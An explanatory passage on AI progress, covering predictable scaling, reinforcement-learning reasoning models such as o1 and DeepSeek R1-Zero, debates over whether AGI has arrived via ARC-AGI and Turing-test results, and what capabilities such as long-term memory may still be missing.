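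OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from experiments that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also predicted how well the model would do on some programming problems, but said that other abilities remained hard to predict. A developer can therefore know fairly well how much a larger model will improve on average without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do.

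Even a smooth improvement can surprise people who don't measure it, such as an advertising firm that tests its copywriting program only on clicks.

### Training models to reason

From 2024, companies put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to do similar things again. OpenAI used this method to train o1, released in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model.

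DeepSeek explained more about its methods. In January 2025 it described an experimental model, R1-Zero, which received rewards mainly for correct final answers to problems that a computer could check. During training its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model also began to write longer solutions and check its own steps, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. This checking was a by-product of training meant to improve its mathematics.

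Next-word training may have given language models more of their problem-solving ability than it first seemed. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that models with added reinforcement training did better than the original models when each had only one attempt at a problem. With hundreds of attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems. On this evidence, the extra training mostly made models more likely to use methods they already had. This may not be true of newer models, which have had much more reinforcement training.

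Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in 2026, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said that it had not specifically trained the model for these skills, which followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Outsiders can't inspect the training to check this, but the claim is plausible, because a programmer who becomes much better at understanding code will also notice more of its mistakes. The result is less surprising than if the model had gained an unrelated skill, because Anthropic was deliberately improving the abilities that security work depends on.

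### Whether AGI has arrived

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Two months later the New York Times treated this as a judgement on the methods, according to Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*. The survey question covered only scaling, and a respondent could think that larger models would not be enough but that similar models with a few additions would be.

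A commenter on Slashdot's post said that the best models scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's tests, while a panel of humans could solve all of it. The commenter doubted that this was a valid test and wanted to see a machine make discoveries from existing data. Both objections were reasonable in May 2025 but are much weaker now. Genewein and colleagues list achievements that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a system that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system.

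Chollet's tests have also become less of an obstacle. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, in which a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the information available to the model. ARC Prize still said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

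Models have also passed a version of Turing's test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute written conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then decide which was which. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been instructed to play a particular kind of person, but only 36% of the time when it hadn't. Five minutes of casual conversation is a poor test of whether a machine can do most kinds of intellectual work.

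Brockman and the head of Nvidia, whose companies benefit from the claim, are among those who say that AGI has arrived. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the language models of the time were general despite their many faults. They compared the models to the first general-purpose computers, which were slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program. The comparison captures the models' breadth, but work such as accounting also requires accuracy.

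Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI. Deutsch would deny that a system is AGI if it cannot create explanations. Genewein and colleagues wrote that year that AGI might arrive within a decade or less, which implies that it had not yet arrived. Much of this is the old disagreement about how to define AGI. A model can prove new theorems and still be unable to learn a company's unwritten habits over six months, and people disagree about how much that inability matters.

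### What may still be missing

One candidate is long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it on Tuesday. A language model's settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so it relies on notes or on earlier text that its developers feed back into it. This works quite well for a customer's address, but much less well for a skill that takes months to acquire.

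Other people think a new idea is missing. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere who studied under Hinton, told the New York Times that existing technology was "not sufficient to get there". The article's main argument was that machines struggle with situations unlike those in their training. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to test that, so the recent scores are evidence against the argument, at least for small artificial worlds with fixed rules.

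Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think that a single model will never be enough. They argue that when one model learns very different tasks, the best settings for one are not the best for another, so it has to compromise. Their remedy is a system that divides a job among specialised agents. To show the advantage, they compare two formulas for the error that remains after training on N examples, leaving out constant factors:

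- single model: N^(−1/D)
- K specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

D measures the complexity of all the tasks together, and d measures the complexity of the hardest single task. If N is ten billion, D is 100 and d is 10, the single model's error is about 0.79. Five specialists would have a lower error, 0.5, but ten would have a higher one, 1. If the number of examples keeps growing and K stays the same, the specialists eventually have the lower error.

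Liao and colleagues' result depends heavily on their assumptions that the tasks separate cleanly, that the system almost always sends each one to the right specialist, and that the single model gains nothing from structure the tasks share. But language models succeeded largely because tasks do overlap. A model that learns to follow an argument in a law textbook can use some of the same ability on a proof. Their argument therefore supports trying agents more than it shows that nothing else will work.

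AGI may also not need another major breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing power per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.5, company spending on computing by about 2.5, and the efficiency of methods by about three. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in methods to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If such changes are enough to reach AGI, the companies already trying to build it will probably make most of them.

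If present systems fall short of general machine intelligence, what they lack could still come from people with another goal, as attention did. A firm that sells tutoring software might find a way for a model to learn from one pupil over several years, because parents would pay for it. A neuroscientist might discover how the brain preserves old memories while forming new ones.

Someone would then have to recognise that the discovery was useful for more than tutoring or neuroscience. This happened quickly with the transformer because Google published its method, and OpenAI built GPT on it within a year. It might take longer next time if the method is kept secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, partly because of competition, and a tutoring company with a valuable method would have the same reason for secrecy.
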